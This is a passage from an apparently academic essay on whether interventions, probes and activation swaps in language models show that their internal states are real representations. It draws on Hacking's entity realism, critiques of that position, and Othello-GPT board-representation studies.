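Researchers can protect a claim from any result by narrowing its domain after each failure. Suppose the researchers in the "key" example notice that all four failures had a plural noun before the verb. They exclude such prompts and report 90 successes out of 90. When the next experiment produces three failures on prompts with adjectives, they exclude all prompts with adjectives. If they continue, the domain becomes a list of the prompts on which the swap worked. The claim is then certain to be true of those prompts, but it can't be used to predict the result on any others.

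It is also easy to find an excuse for excluding the prompts on which an intervention fails. Suppose it fails on four prompts, and consider 20 irrelevant features that each divide the prompts in half, such as whether the prompt has an even number of letters. For any one feature, the chance that all four failures fall in the same half is about 1 in 8. If the features are independent, the chance that this happens for at least one of them is about 93 per cent. Excluding that half of the prompts would give a perfect score even if the failures were random.

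Researchers can prevent this by fixing the boundary of their claim in advance. Eftekharizadeh divided the questions into a set for developing the methods, a set for choosing details such as the layer, and a test set. The rules for passing were final before the test, and a method that failed on the test set couldn't be replaced with a new one for another attempt. Researchers who learn something from a failure can still narrow their claim, but they need new prompts to test the narrower version. However, planning in advance doesn't stop cautious researchers from choosing a tiny, safe domain from the beginning.

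Researchers can set a better boundary if they know the mechanism. Suppose they find that an attention head sets the direction's value by attending to the most recent noun that doesn't follow a preposition. In "The key to the cabinets", this is "key", so the value is right. In "The key the men lost", it is "men", so the value should be wrong. The researchers now have a reason to exclude certain relative clauses, even in sentences they have never tested. They also have a reason to include "The key to the cabinets in the rooms".

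A boundary of this kind implies that the swap should work inside it and that, outside it, the direction should fail by following "men" instead of "key". If the direction correctly stays singular in "The key the men lost", the researchers have misunderstood the mechanism, even though their claim about the original domain still holds. Researchers who trim the domain to save a claim don't run this risk, because they predict nothing outside it. So excluding a failure seems legitimate when the researchers can explain the exclusion in terms that cover new inputs and then test the explanation. Otherwise they should count the failure as an error and report the lower score.

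### When a failure outside the domain matters inside it

A failure outside the stated domain can't contradict a claim that covers only that domain, but it can still be a good reason to give the claim up. Not every such failure is a good reason. A mercury thermometer stops working below about −39 °C, where mercury freezes, but nobody concludes that it was never a thermometer. The open-air thermoscopes of the early seventeenth century, by contrast, responded to air pressure as well as temperature. They looked like good thermometers on days of steady pressure, but even then their readings depended on both quantities.

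A failed swap doesn't by itself show which kind of failure occurred. Suppose researchers insert the value from "The children" into "The key over there" and the model doesn't produce "are". They should first check whether the model writes "are" after "The children" without any intervention. If it doesn't, the model already gets the verb wrong for "children", so the swap had no correct value to transfer.

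If the model does write "are", the next step is to read the direction's value on "The children" and similar nouns. If the value is correctly plural but changing it to singular doesn't change the verb, the model probably uses another route for irregular nouns. The claim about "key" then still holds, and its range is clearer. If the value is instead singular for "children", "men" and "mice", although the model gives all of them plural verbs, the direction probably marks the ending -s. That would also have been the better description of it in the "key" prompts, where being plural and ending in -s coincided, so the failure refutes the original claim about content rather than just limiting its range.

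The claim that the direction represents plural subjects everywhere would be false in either case. If the network uses another route, the local claim is still true, but if the direction marks -s, only the claim about control is still true.

### One state behind many behaviours

Researchers can't test every sentence, so any useful claim will go beyond the cases they have tried. One justification for this is that a single state causes many different behaviours. The philosopher Martin Davies made this idea precise in a 1990 account of tacit knowledge, and *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) applies it to language models.

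Davies wanted to describe systems that fall between those that store a rule explicitly and those whose behaviour merely fits one. His main condition is causal systematicity, which requires that if several transitions from input to output share a pattern, one component, a "causal common factor", helps to cause them all. Budding's example is a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions. It might have memorized each sentence about the Eiffel Tower separately, or it might process them all through one component. Both networks would produce the same outputs. If researchers change the shared component so that it favours "Berlin", the completions of all the Eiffel Tower sentences should change, while in the memorizing network, changing one completion leaves the others unchanged.

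Davies thought that neural networks with distributed activations couldn't meet his conditions. He also required inputs with the same meaning to share some property that sends them to the same component, and a network's activations for "coffee" differ between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that the activations only need to be close enough for later layers to treat them alike. This change is reasonable because the argument depends on one component processing the inputs that share a meaning. But showing that activations are close enough requires evidence from interventions, because later layers can still process two nearby activations differently.

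Budding's evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), who changed weights in one MLP of a language model to alter its answers about a single fact, such as which city contains the Eiffel Tower. The change usually carried over to differently worded sentences about the same fact, and it mostly did not affect answers about other facts. Both results matter, the second because a component that affected every answer would be a common cause of many behaviours, and we should not say that such a component represents the Eiffel Tower's location.

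Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Neither result was perfect. Later researchers also found that edits in other places could work about as well, which is another sign that a successful edit doesn't show where a fact is stored. The edits that failed on rephrased prompts are another reason for caution.

A common factor makes it reasonable to generalize because success on one behaviour is then evidence of success on others. Suppose researchers give equal odds to two hypotheses about the "key" direction. If the direction is a common factor, a swap has a 95 per cent chance of working on any new kind of output, such as pronouns. If the model keeps a separate marker for each kind, the chance is only 20 per cent. Before any test, the swap therefore has a 57.5 per cent chance of working on a new kind of output. If it works on "has", "them" and "these", the odds favour a common factor by about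 107 to 1, and the chance of success on a fourth kind rises to about 94 per cent. More successes with "is" and "are" would not raise that chance in the same way. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their exact values.

### Extending a claim through its mechanism

Researchers who understand a mechanism well enough can sometimes justify extending a claim to new cases without sampling them. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) gives the example of a system that stores a map of six places and the passages between them. The system finds routes by breadth-first search, which looks at all the places one step away, then all those two steps away, and so on. Because the search reaches places in order of distance, the first route it finds to a place must be a shortest one. Anyone who knows that the map is accurate and that the system runs the search correctly can therefore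 trust its answer for a pair of places that nobody has tested.

The same argument limits the claim to shortest routes on this map. It doesn't cover travel times that change during the day or a map with a missing passage, and it gives no reason to think that the system could map another place. Wu imagines two systems with the same map and search procedure, and gives both a complete list of the passages in a new place. One records the list as a new map, and the other keeps using the old one. Even asking every possible question about the original map would not have revealed this difference.

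Wu sorts such extensions into five rows, each of which pairs an established achievement with what it supports and what it leaves open.

| What researchers have established | What they can attribute | What needs further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The system tracks something across different presentations, and this affects what it does | Recognition over the supported range of presentations | Learning to track new things |
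| The system uses a rule or structure, and researchers know when it gives correct results | Classification and inference throughout the supported domain, including untested cases | Discovering or rebuilding the rule or structure |
| The system repeatedly learns from complete descriptions | Learning and using what someone describes to it | Learning the same things from examples |
| The system repeatedly learns from examples that determine the answer | Learning from examples within the supported family of tasks | Choosing which examples to look for |
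| The system keeps and reuses what it has learned across stated interruptions | Retention under those conditions | Longer or broader retention |

The rows are not levels of intelligence, because one system might keep a map for years without being able to make one, while another makes good maps but loses them whenever it restarts. Wu also wants researchers to say exactly which system has an ability. Studdiford and Misra's models learned new nouns while the researchers were training new embeddings. So the model and the training procedure together learned the nouns, and the experiment doesn't show that the trained model could learn a noun from a prompt alone.

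For the "key" direction, swaps that work across many nouns and constructions belong in the first row. They support the claim that the model recognizes plural subjects over the range of sentences the researchers tested. The researchers would have to know how the model finds the subject, and when that procedure gives the right answer, to move to the second row. They could then make a claim about a sentence with five nouns between subject and verb, even if their longest test sentence had three.

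Wu's example of a real network that reaches the second row is a small transformer that Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained to add numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30 per cent of the possible pairs, worked out the procedure it used, and confirmed with targeted ablations that the procedure mattered. Their explanation also covers the other pairs, but it gives no reason to think that the trained network could work out a different operation from a few examples.

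Few networks are as well understood as this one. Wu accepts that an approximate mechanism may support only a fallible prediction over a stated distribution, and even a detailed explanation gave no guarantee for about half of the group-multiplication networks. A claim extended on the basis of a mechanism is also only as secure as the evidence for that mechanism. If two mechanisms fit the results within the domain but differ outside it, researchers have to distinguish between them before using either to extend the claim.

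## Whether being able to control a state shows that the representation is real

Suppose all six premises hold for the "key" prompts. The swap works, the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes, no rival mechanism or content fits the results as well, and the researchers claim nothing about other sentences. They conclude that the network really represents a plural subject in these prompts. An instrumentalist could accept every finding and still treat the conclusion as a convenient way of talking, as when astronomers say that the sun rises.

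One reply is that the state must exist because researchers can control it. Philosophers of science have debated a careful version of this argument since the 1980s, mostly about electrons.

### Hacking's argument about electrons

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking described an experiment at Stanford in which physicists looked for electric charges smaller than an electron's. They watched how a superconducting ball moved in a field, and sprayed it with electrons or positrons to remove any charge it already had. Hacking wrote of these particles, "So far as I'm concerned, if you can spray them, then they are real."

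The slogan makes it sound as if anything we can manipulate is real, but the argument is narrower. The physicists weren't testing whether electrons exist. They were using electrons to look for something else. Nanay (2019), in *Entity Realism About Mental Representations*, quotes a fuller statement by Hacking, which comes to this:

1. Experimenters understand some of the causal properties of electrons well.
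2. They regularly build new kinds of device that use these properties to investigate less certain parts of nature.
3. The devices work often enough.
4. When we use things as tools of inquiry in this way, we are entitled to regard them as real.

So we are entitled to regard electrons as real, a position philosophers call entity realism. It requires believing only what Hacking called "home truths" about electrons, the working knowledge needed to set up the experiment, rather than a complete theory of them. It is not enough that electrons produce an effect. If physicists proposed electrons to explain a change in the ball's charge, they would be inferring a cause from how well it explains the effect, and Hacking wanted to avoid that kind of reasoning.

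### Using a state as a tool

In the invented experiment, the researchers pick a direction because swapping along it switches the verb, and then confirm on new prompts that it does. Testing on new prompts guards against picking a direction that worked only by chance on the original ones. But the researchers are still testing the effect they selected the direction for, and they don't use the direction to learn about anything else. They are like physicists who spray a ball only to see whether spraying changes its charge. Most steering experiments are similar, even when the result is useful. Someone who adds a vector to make a model more polite is using it as a tool, but not yet to investigate something else.

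Studdiford and Misra came closer to Hacking's standard when they applied interventions prepared with real nouns to newly learned ones. They used the interventions to find out what the models had learned about the new nouns. Researchers could go further and study how the model chooses pronouns by setting a number direction to plural and recording which attention heads respond.

Meeting the standard doesn't show that a state represents anything. In the three-unit network, swapping along the diagonal direction sets the output to any chosen value through a unit that is normally dormant. If the output fed into a second network, researchers could use this swap to study the second network, and it would work every time. Hacking's argument then implies that the diagonal direction is real, and it is, in the sense that it exists and has these effects. But on ordinary runs the signal reaches the output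 by another route, so the direction doesn't do what a representation of the input would do.

### Objections to entity realism

Resnik (1994), in *Hacking's Experimental Realism*, describes Hacking as moving the defence of realism from representation to intervention, but doubts that the move succeeds. In a passage quoted in Gelfert (2003), *Manipulative success and the unreal*, he argues that nobody can rationally claim to use something as a tool without evidence that it exists, and that this evidence involves its explaining some phenomena. The Stanford physicists could see only that a ball's motion changed. They still had to rely on inference to the best explanation to say that they had sprayed it with electrons.

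Richard Reiner and Robert Pierson split this inference into two steps. The experimenter first infers that something unobserved caused the effect on a particular occasion, and then that one kind of thing was responsible on every occasion, "rather than two kinds or a thousand kinds". The second step has already failed for at least one neural network, whose apparent record of entailment turned out to be two records of individual words. The researchers had manipulated something real each time, but not the thing they had named. Gelfert compares such errors to blaming Jack the Ripper for murders in Victorian London if contaminated water had actually driven many people to commit one each. The name would then have referred to nobody.

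Gelfert's main objection concerns quasi-particles. Physicists who study solids often describe the joint behaviour of many particles as if it were that of a single particle. In a semiconductor, for example, the absence of an electron can behave like a particle with a positive charge. Physicists call it a hole, and engineers design transistors that work by moving holes around. Gelfert argues that experiments with quasi-particles pass Hacking's test, but that quasi-particles are illusions, because only the ordinary particles are there. Even someone who distrusts theory should accept that they are illusions, since this follows from the home truths that entity realists already rely on. If so, successfully manipulating a thing doesn't guarantee that it exists.

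If this is right, the same argument applies to directions in activation space, which are also collective. No single unit of the network contains the number direction, just as no single electron is a hole. But "illusion" seems too strong, because a sound wave is also nothing over and above the movement of many particles, and few people would call sound waves unreal. Holes instead show that successfully manipulating something doesn't settle what kind of thing it is. An engineer who thought holes were tiny positive particles and tried to extract one from the crystal would be making a mistake that years of building transistors had not revealed.

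Dudley Shapere objected that Hacking's test is also too strict, because it tends to treat things we can't interfere with as things we can't use. Nobody can manipulate a gravitational lens (a massive object that bends light from more distant ones), and Hacking was reluctant to accept that astronomers had observed one. Yet astronomers use these lenses to study distant galaxies, and most think there is good evidence that the lenses exist.

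### Later defences

Later entity realists have tried to answer these objections by saying more exactly what an experiment has to show. *A Dialogue among Recent Views of Entity Realism* (Khalili, 2023) compares several of their proposals and combines them.

Matthias Egg allows inference from effects to causes only under three conditions. The observable consequences of the hypothesis must be true, no other serious hypothesis may explain the evidence, and the hypothesis must attribute a property to a concrete thing that someone could, at least in principle, modify. In 1930, for example, physicists could not account for some of the energy in a type of radioactive decay. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected particle, later named the neutrino, carried it away, while Niels Bohr suggested that energy was conserved only on average. Pauli's hypothesis meets the third condition because we understand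 what it would mean to change how much energy a particle carries, but Bohr's fails it because it names no cause. The condition also helps with Shapere's objection, because it doesn't require anyone to carry out the change. For instance, we know what would happen to the tides if the moon's mass changed, even though nobody can change it.

Markus Eronen relies on robustness, the idea that the more independent ways scientists have of detecting, measuring or producing something, the better their reasons for believing in it. Khalili combines these ideas into the criterion that properties of a certain type are real insofar as they alone can be inferred, in Egg's sense, from evidence that scientists obtained in several independent ways.

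The direction for the order of names in GPT-2's residual stream meets this criterion fairly well, because two independent methods found similar directions. The direction in the MLP does badly, because only the search for successful swaps supported it. But Egg's demand that no other hypothesis explain the evidence is very close to premise 3, and independent detection is one of the main ways to support premise 2. These defences make entity realism more plausible, but they also mean that being able to control something is no longer enough to show that it is real.

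### From electrons to mental representations

Some psychologists and philosophers try to explain perception and action without representations. Nanay thinks entity realism answers them. On this view, if changing what a representation represents directly influences behaviour, we have strong reason to believe that the representation is real, whatever we think of representational theories of the mind in general.

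His evidence comes from experiments on reaching and grasping, in which researchers changed the position or size of an object and measured the path of the arm or the width of the grip. Drayson (2025), in *Representations are (still) theoretical posits*, counters that the researchers manipulated the object, not the representation. They inferred that the representation had changed because this would explain the change in behaviour. The equivalent for a language model would be to replace "key" with "keys" in the prompt, see the verb change, and conclude that one had manipulated an internal state.

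In a 1990 study, researchers electrically stimulated monkeys' neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys then moved their eyes in that direction more often. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini cited this study in 2018 in arguing that neural representations are as real as neurons because neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate them.

Drayson accepts that such experiments manipulate neural states. But a sceptic about representations can accept this too, and say that the neurons cause eye movements without representing motion. A state is a representation because of its content, which electrodes can't detect. In Egg's terms, content is an auxiliary property, meaning that scientists attribute it to a thing only through a theoretical model. The stimulation therefore supports realism about a neural state, but not about that state as a representation. Interchange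 interventions are far more precise than electrodes, but they insert numbers rather than contents, so they have the same limitation.

The claim that scientists observe representations has a similar weakness. Most brain scans measure changes in blood oxygen, from which researchers have to infer neural activity. Recordings from single neurons are more direct. But to decide whether the recorded activity is a representation, Thomson and Piccinini check whether it carries information about something, varies systematically with it, and guides behaviour, so they are applying a theory of representation to what they observe. Researchers can read every activation in a neural network exactly, but they still need such a theory to conclude that 768 numbers represent a plural subject.

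Drayson concludes that representations are still theoretical posits, which we should believe in if our best-supported theories include them. Experiments matter because they support those theories. Her paper is about brains, but the reasoning applies equally to networks. It is compatible with networks having representations, and it explains why we would still need a theory of content however many swaps succeeded.

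### Finding the same vehicle twice

Some philosophers respond by being realists only about vehicles, the patterns of activity that carry content. They hold that these patterns are real but that their content depends partly on how researchers choose to describe them. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, argues that this view also faces a difficulty. The usual reason to think that a pattern is real, and not an artefact of one method, is that researchers can find it again at another time, in another brain or with another tool. To do so, they need to know which similarities make it the same pattern.

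Neuroscientists often don't know which physical property is the vehicle of a representation. When a neuron fires in response to a stimulus, the vehicle could be each electrical spike, the sequence of spikes, or the average firing rate. Even if they settle on the rate, they have to decide how close two rates must be to count as the same. In practice they use coarse-graining, which means averaging, smoothing or otherwise ignoring some of the variation. Mace thinks this is good science but poor support for realism, because coarse-graining might lump different vehicles together or discard details that the brain depends on. Interventions on brains don't solve the problem, since they are too imprecise to show which property has the causal powers.

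Interventions on networks are exact, yet a version of the problem remains. Suppose the activations for singular and plural subjects differ only along a direction u, by an amount d, and the model switches verbs when the value along u moves more than halfway from one to the other. Now suppose that researchers swap along another direction, v, at an angle θ to u. The value along u then moves by

d cos²θ

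which is more than half of d whenever θ is less than 45 degrees. Every direction within 45 degrees of u would therefore have an IIA of 100 per cent. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.78, like the pair in GPT-2, would be well inside this limit, since 0.78² is about 0.61. A perfect score therefore picks out a large family of directions. Researchers can narrow it by measuring how far the probabilities move, not just which verb wins, and by finding out which direction later layers read.

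They would still have to say whether the vehicle is the direction at one layer, the related directions at several layers, or the neurons that write to them. But these are often different descriptions of one process, and a thing can exist without sharp boundaries, as mountains do. The vehicle is also easy to find again within a single trained network, because the direction has the same coordinates on every run. Uncertainty about what counts as the vehicle is a more serious problem for a claim about language models in general. Two models have different coordinates, so the researcher has to match their states by the roles they play, and needs a theory of which roles matter.

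### The no-miracles argument

Realists can also argue from success instead of control. Hilary Putnam defended scientific realism by saying that it is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the same reasoning to networks:

1. Trained networks are extraordinarily good at making accurate predictions about new cases, both on narrow tasks such as playing Go and on general ones such as modelling language.
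2. If their representations and computations didn't at least roughly correspond to things and laws in the training data, and so in the world, this success would be miraculous.
3. We should prefer an explanation of the success that doesn't involve a miracle.

They conclude that the representations in a successful network correspond to things in the world, and that the theory implicit in the network is a useful guide to the true structure of its task.

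They then apply the same argument to researchers' explanations of networks. Suppose an explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions show that those activations meet Harding's criteria for representation. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong, so we have reason to think it roughly matches what the network does.

The second premise is the weak one. Bas van Fraassen replied to Putnam that theories can succeed without a miracle, because scientists discard the unsuccessful ones. Similarly, training discards weights that predict badly, and DAS discards directions that don't change the output. Selection explains why the surviving weights and directions worked on past cases, but not why they keep working on new ones. Realists can fairly say that correspondence with the world explains this continued success.

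However, a much simpler explanation may be available when the new cases closely resemble the old. The truth probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested did well on a topic missing from their training data, but not when the sentences contained negations. A property that merely correlates with truth in simple sentences was probably enough for the probes to succeed on that topic.

A successful intervention is stronger evidence for a claim when it would have been unlikely to succeed if the claim were false. Suppose researchers initially think there is a 10 per cent chance that a direction represents plural subjects, and a 95 per cent chance that their test will succeed if it does. If half of the directions that do not represent plural subjects would also pass, because the researchers searched many directions and measured a choice between two verbs, success raises the probability only to about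 17 per cent. If only one in twenty would pass, success raises it to about 68 per cent.

These invented figures also show why a narrow task can provide strong evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the network that adds numbers modulo 113 as an example of a successful explanation. The task is very narrow, but the explanation makes detailed predictions about the activations at each stage, and a wrong explanation would be unlikely to get them all right. The XOR networks, by contrast, have only four possible inputs and no new cases to predict, and thousands of explanations pass, so it is not surprising that a false one does.

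The first use of the argument also concerns the success of a whole network, which is weak evidence about any one state in it. A model that is excellent at verb agreement probably tracks number somehow, but its success doesn't show that a particular direction tracks it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that each network has a single ideal explanation of its behaviour. Success doesn't establish that either, since a network that used two mechanisms side by side would be just as successful.

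### Four positions on the same evidence

In 1991 the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a position between realism and instrumentalism. On his view, a pattern in data is real if one can use it to describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. The description can have exceptions, and the pattern exists whether or not anyone notices it. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, see linguistic structures as real patterns that help us understand both brains and language models. They cite probes and causal interventions as evidence that language models represent hierarchical structure.

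Dennett's test can be applied fairly literally. Suppose someone has a model's activations on a set of prompts and wants to record whether the model gave the higher probability to "is" or "are" on each. A plain list takes one bit per prompt. They could instead record the number direction, with the rule that high values go with "are", and then list the exceptions. In a model the size of GPT-2 Small, the direction consists of 768 numbers, or 6,144 bits at 8 bits each. For 100 prompts, the plain list takes only 100 bits, far fewer than the direction. For 10,000 prompts with a 4 per cent rate of exceptions, the exceptions take about 2,400 bits, so the direction and exceptions together take about 8,600 bits, compared with 10,000 for the plain list. The same direction could therefore be a real pattern over a wide domain but not over a very small one.

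The table compares what the four positions imply about the "key" direction.

| Position | What "the direction represents a plural subject" means | If the swap fails on a new construction | If two conflicting labels predict equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted realism | The network has a state with this content wherever it deals with plural subjects | The claim is false, unless the test was faulty | At most one is true |
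| Local realism | The network has a state with this content in the "key" prompts | The claim survives, unless the failure reveals another content or mechanism | At most one is true |
| Real patterns | The label captures a regularity that shortens the description of the network | The pattern is less extensive, and may no longer shorten the description | Both patterns may be real |
| Instrumentalism | The label helps to predict and control the verb | The label is less useful | Researchers may use either |

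Evidence from one sentence frame gives little support to unrestricted realism. It can support any of the other three positions, and the choice between them depends partly on whether one thinks that, in calling a state a representation, we claim anything about its content beyond what we can predict from it.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, offers a way to be a realist without answering that question. Richmond asks what the word "represents" helps scientists do, whereas philosophers usually assume that explanations in terms of representations work by attributing a special property to part of the brain, and then try to define that property. If you found an unfamiliar computer on a beach, you would probably think of its electrical states as representing 1s and 0s, because this would let you use the structure of logic as a model of the circuits. Similarly, when neuroscientists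 say that a brain area represents faces, they use the relation between an object's visible features and its being a face as a model of the causal steps inside the brain.

Richmond holds that models using the word "representation" can be literally true of the brain's causal structure, and that they can explain cognition as well as predict it. Similarly, an ecologist can truthfully explain a fall in the number of fish by a loss of trees, even if no biologist can define "tree" or "fish". This distinguishes the view from instrumentalism, even though the word is there to help with modelling. The view also differs from fictionalism, because nobody has to pretend that the brain has some special representational property.

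Applying this approach to the "key" direction makes premise 4 much less important. Researchers can use the rule of subject–verb agreement as a model of the network, with the direction playing the role of grammatical number, and ask whether the network's causal structure matches the model. But facts about content then become hard to separate from facts about which model serves the researchers' purposes. That is acceptable if the aim is to explain how the network chooses verbs, but less satisfying if the aim is to find out whether the network is right or wrong about the world, because Richmond lets researchers decide what counts as misrepresentation partly by what suits the model.

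### Whether local realism is instrumentalism under another name

A critic might say that local realists have already given up realism, because they make claims only about the cases where interventions have succeeded and take no position on others. An instrumentalist would make the same predictions about the "key" prompts and be just as cautious about other sentences, so calling the representation "real" appears to add nothing.

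Whether a claim is realist or instrumentalist doesn't depend on how many cases it covers. Some enzymes break down starch only within a certain range of temperatures, but that doesn't make their doing so a useful fiction. Electron holes exist only inside a material, but the description of how they move there is more than a device for predicting currents. An instrumentalist, meanwhile, could apply the number direction to every sentence in English and still treat it as just a handy label.

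Local realism also rules out claims that a simple instrumentalist could accept. In the three-unit network, the diagonal swap gives the predicted output for every pair of inputs, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the output. A local realist still has to deny that the diagonal direction normally carries the input to the output, even within the domain where every swap succeeds. A claim therefore goes beyond simple instrumentalism if it could be false even though all its predictions about the output were correct, as claims that depend on premises 2 to 5 could be.

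A more careful instrumentalist would reply that other experiments reveal the difference. If researchers hold the dormant unit at 0, the diagonal swap stops working, so a label that ignores this is a worse tool. This is a good reply, and an instrumentalist who cares about the results of every possible intervention, both inside the network and at the output, will reject nearly all the claims that a local realist rejects. The two will run the same experiments and usually agree on what to report.

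The local realist and the instrumentalist can still disagree when two accounts of the direction conflict about the mechanism but predict the same result for every test that anyone can currently perform. The local realist thinks that at least one account is mistaken, so there is something left to discover. The instrumentalist may use whichever is simpler. A similar disagreement arises over content when people agree about the entire mechanism, as with the frog and the fly. The instrumentalist's position is stronger in that case, because the local realist needs a theory of content to explain what would make one answer correct.

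The critic is right about researchers who call a direction a real representation but would withdraw the claim only if the swaps stopped working, and about those who narrow the domain after each failure until no failures remain. These researchers are claiming only that the intervention works where it works. A local realist has to set the domain's boundary independently of where the intervention succeeds, and has to be willing to give up the claim if the network turns out to produce the same outputs in another way.

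## Two worked cases: Othello positions and Manhattan streets

An invented experiment can test each premise separately, but the evidence about real networks is more uneven, as two well-studied examples show. One network predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, and the other predicts a taxi's turns in Manhattan. Each deals with one narrow domain whose rules researchers know exactly, so they can work out what a correct representation of the board or the streets would contain.

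### A network that receives only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A legal move traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose A4 holds a black disc, B4 holds a white one and C4 is empty. Black can play at C4 because this traps the disc at B4. If B4 were black, Black could play at C4 only if the move trapped a white disc along another line.

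In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 110,000 championship games. The first version's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 5.17 per cent for the championship version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

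The researchers then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong on only 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer. On random weights, the same kind of probe was wrong on at least 25 per cent, so the low error rate wasn't due only to computation in the probes.

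To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe reported a board on which one disc had the opposite colour. If a is the activation and L is the probe's error relative to the desired board, each step of the edit is

a → a − α ∂L/∂a

where α sets the size of the step. They edited layer 4 and every later layer, because a change to one layer alone tends not to last. In one example, the network restored the disc's original colour in the very next layer.

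The researchers compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's N most probable moves. They counted every illegal move in the network's list and every legal move missing from it as an error. Across 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for the network's predictions before the edit. Each illegal move in the list displaces a legal one and so adds two errors. The network therefore listed an average of 0.06 illegal moves per position, which means that at least 94 per cent of the positions had none.

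Another 1,000 edits produced boards that can't arise in play, and the average error fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have learned which moves follow these boards, which suggests that it works out legal moves from the squares. The edits could be working through a dormant route, since they create activations that no input produces. But that route would have to give the right list of moves for hundreds of different boards, which is much less likely than a dormant route that switches one verb form.

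### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

The linear probes had failed because of their labels. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network trained on random games marks each disc as belonging to the player who moves next or to the opponent. Let m be 1 for a disc belonging to the player who moves next and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then t × m, with 1 for black. A linear probe can add multiples of t and m but can't multiply them, so it can't compute the colour from an activation that carries t and m separately. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes were right on 99.6 per cent of squares at the best layer, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

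The researchers could now edit the board by adding a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at each layer. The table compares their results with those of the earlier method.

| Edit | Method | Average errors before | Average errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a disc, possible board | Non-linear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Reverse a disc, impossible board | Non-linear probe | 2.59 | 0.06 |
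| Reverse a disc | Added vector | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | Added vector | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Edit a square in the second half of the game | Added vector | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The earlier edits scored nearly perfectly, but they could not have shown that "black" was the wrong label. On any given turn, changing a disc from black to white also changes it from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse, so both descriptions predict the same new moves. Researchers can tell the two apart only by comparing turns, because the same vector makes a disc black when black is to move and white when white is to move.

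The label "empty" raises a similar question. Discs never leave the board in Othello, so apart from the four squares that start with discs, a square is empty exactly when nobody has played there. The network seems to start from the record of play. Attention heads in the first layer pass on which moves have occurred, and what they write for a move points almost opposite to the "empty" direction for that square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86. But removing the disc at B4 should also make C4 illegal if no other line allows it, whereas if the direction only recorded that a move was still available, the removal should affect only whether B4 is a possible move. The average error of 0.02 after removals shows that the network gets such consequences right, so "empty" is a good description of how later layers use the state.

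### Shortcuts late in the game

The board directions don't explain everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where their probe classified all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the network's provisional predictions contained exactly the legal moves. From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this happened more often as the game went on.

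Getting all 64 squares right is a strict test, since a probe that was right on 99 per cent of squares, with independent errors, would get a whole board right only about 53 per cent of the time. But the pattern remained when the researchers required the probe to get only 90 per cent of the squares right, or only those that made each legal move possible. They suggest that the network may use simpler rules late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Since edits to the board still worked in the second half of the game, the network probably uses both the board and simpler rules.

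The network also has directions that mark which discs the latest move flipped, and subtracting one of these reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49. It would therefore be too strong to claim that the "mine" and "yours" directions are the network's only record of the board.

### Other models and other tasks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven kinds of language model on the same games. After training on 2,000 random games, the models made illegal moves between 34 and 77 per cent of the time, but after training on the full set, the rate was below 0.1 per cent for every model. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate was 3 to 6 per cent for those trained on random games and 22 to 37 per cent for those trained on championship games.

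They also found that simple linear maps could closely align the models' internal features, and they regard this as stronger evidence for a board representation than the earlier probes. The alignment does show that the result isn't specific to one design. But the features came from the last hidden layer, where models that predict the same legal moves might resemble each other however they computed them. The interventions are better evidence that a network uses a representation of the board.

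Othello-GPT's training data also makes a large difference. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced some of the network's moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games still produced nearly perfect games, but the championship version failed immediately. Its board representation also seems to be worse. Li and colleagues' best non-linear probes misclassified 9.4 per cent of squares in the championship version, or about six per board.

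A network might also represent the board well enough to predict moves without using that representation for anything else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how models extrapolate from a small amount of information about a new task. The Othello models tended to group boards by their legal next moves. Suppose two boards allow the same moves, but black has twenty discs on one and thirty on the other. A model with this tendency could easily confuse them when learning to identify which player is ahead.

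### A definition of a world model

Researchers often summarize results like these by saying that the network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the phrase a precise meaning. Let w be a state of the world, o(w) the input it gives rise to, and f₁ the part of the network that turns this input into an activation. The activation contains a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

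g(f₁(o(w))) = φ(w).

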